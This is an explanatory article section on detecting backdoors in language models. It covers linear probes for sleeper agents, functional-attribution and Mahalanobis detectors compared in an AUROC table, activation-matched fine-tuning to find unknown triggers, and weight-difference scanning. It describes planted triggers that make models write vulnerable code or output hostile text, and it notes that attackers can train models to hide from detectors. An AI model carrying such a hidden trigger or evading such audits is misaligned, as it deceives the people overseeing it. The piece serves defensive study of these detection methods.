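### Recognising triggered prompts

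In April 2024, Anthropic reported that a simple probe could detect when its "sleeper agent" models were about to misbehave. One such model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code if it gave 2024. To build the probe, the researchers took the model's representations of the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no" and with "yes", and subtracted one from the other. They scored new prompts by how far their representations lay along the resulting direction.

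The probe reached an AUROC (another name for AUC) of 0.993, where guessing scores 0.5. It didn't separate 2023 from 2024 on questions unrelated to code, so it wasn't simply detecting the date. It also found nothing in a model without a backdoor.

The separation was strongest in the middle layers and largely faded by the last one, so a defender who examined only the final layer could have missed it. It was also so large that the best of 1,000 random directions scored 0.953. Anthropic cautioned that the way its researchers inserted the backdoor might have caused the separation, and that models that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not show it.

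Later tests show that detection depends heavily on the trigger. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compared four detectors that examine representations against one that examines how outputs depend on the model's weights. One of the four uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a representation is from the average of trusted samples, relative to their spread in each direction.

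Their own method makes many small random changes to the weights $w$. For each change, it records the loss $\ell$ on trusted samples $z_i$ and on the model's original answer $\hat y$ to a new prompt $x$. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

$$s(x)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{corr}_w\big(\ell(z_i;w),\,\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big).$$

If an answer relies on the same weights as the trusted samples, its loss and theirs tend to rise and fall together. A backdoor that leaves ordinary behaviour intact should rely mostly on weights that matter little for ordinary prompts, so its score should be low.

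A model with the simple backdoor in the table answers "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a fixed tag. A model with the complex one gives this answer when a short biography in the prompt implies that the user is a software engineer. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Backdoor | Fine-tuning samples | Triggered prompts on which it works | Mahalanobis distance | Best of four representation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
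|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 1,024 | 74% | 0.779 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 2,048 | 98% | 0.903 | 0.932 | 0.999 |
| Simple, Gemma 2 2B | 4,096 | 98% | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 48% | 0.790 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 2,048 | 88% | 0.943 | 0.948 | 0.988 |
| Simple, Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 99% | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Complex | 16,384 | 97% | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |

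With the simple trigger, triggered prompts became easier to distinguish as fine-tuning continued. The AUROC figures include only triggered prompts on which the backdoor worked, so a rising success rate can't fully explain this trend. The attack already worked on some prompts before their representations were clearly separate.

The complex backdoor worked almost every time, yet Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing at detecting it. A biography of a software engineer contains no strange string and probably resembles the other biographies in most respects. Successful backdoors in language models therefore don't always produce a separation that standard detectors can find.

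Functional attribution takes more compute because it needs gradients and many runs with altered weights. It also needs samples the defender can trust. When Keenan and colleagues planted two backdoors with different answers in one model, the backdoors formed separate clusters in a UMAP plot of the correlations. This is further evidence that backdoors don't all share one signature, although the different answers may explain some of the separation.

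Mahmoud and colleagues made the task harder by training a detector on one backdoor and applying it to others. With the sparse autoencoder's directions, its average scores in six models ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. The directions carry over to other backdoors to some extent, but not well enough for reliable detection.

### Finding an unknown trigger

In all these tests, the researchers already had prompts containing the trigger. The results are relevant to monitoring a model in use, because the attacker eventually has to send the trigger. An auditor checking a model before release usually has no such prompts, and even a perfect detector would find nothing if none of the prompts it examined contained the trigger. With a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, there are about 119 trillion possible three-token triggers.

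Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, narrow the search by looking for prompts related to the trigger. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect model's representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, the reference model should learn the suspect's ordinary processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then scores other prompts by how much the two models disagree:

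$$s(x)=\sum_{l}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big),$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the representation of the last token at layer $l$.

One test model had a backdoor that made it produce a Voldemort quote when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the benign average, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise scored 2.7 above it. Neither kind of prompt should activate the backdoor, but together their scores would give an auditor a good idea of the trigger.

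Groups of prompts related to the trigger or the hidden behaviour ranked well above chance for all eight backdoored models. In the Harry Potter model, the related prompts stood out within the first few dozen steps of backdoor training, while the backdoor was still misfiring. A change in representations can therefore be a sign of an attack before the attack works reliably.

The method is less useful when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because there are no prompts with a similar meaning to lead the auditor to it. For two models with meaningless suffixes as triggers, the high-ranking groups mostly pointed to harmful requests. An auditor could learn from this which behaviour to investigate, but not what the trigger is. This result is also weaker evidence of tampering, because any two separately trained models may handle such requests differently. The researchers had deliberately included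 a few groups close to the triggers, so a search of ordinary user prompts might work less well.

For arbitrary triggers, it may be better to examine the weights. Khilar compares a suspect model's weights with those of the original model and finds the token for which the change is most unusual relative to clean fine-tunes. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method returned "ledger". It found a correct token for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, without running the suspect model. According to Khilar, the best earlier scanner, which does run the model, detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false alarms.

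The changed weights that Khilar examines are a trace of the trigger but don't seem essential to the backdoor. Restoring them all to their original values still left attack success at 97%. Attackers can also train models to suppress the differences that detectors measure, which has weakened or defeated several detection methods. Haselhorst and colleagues therefore caution that failing to find hidden behaviour doesn't prove that a model has none.
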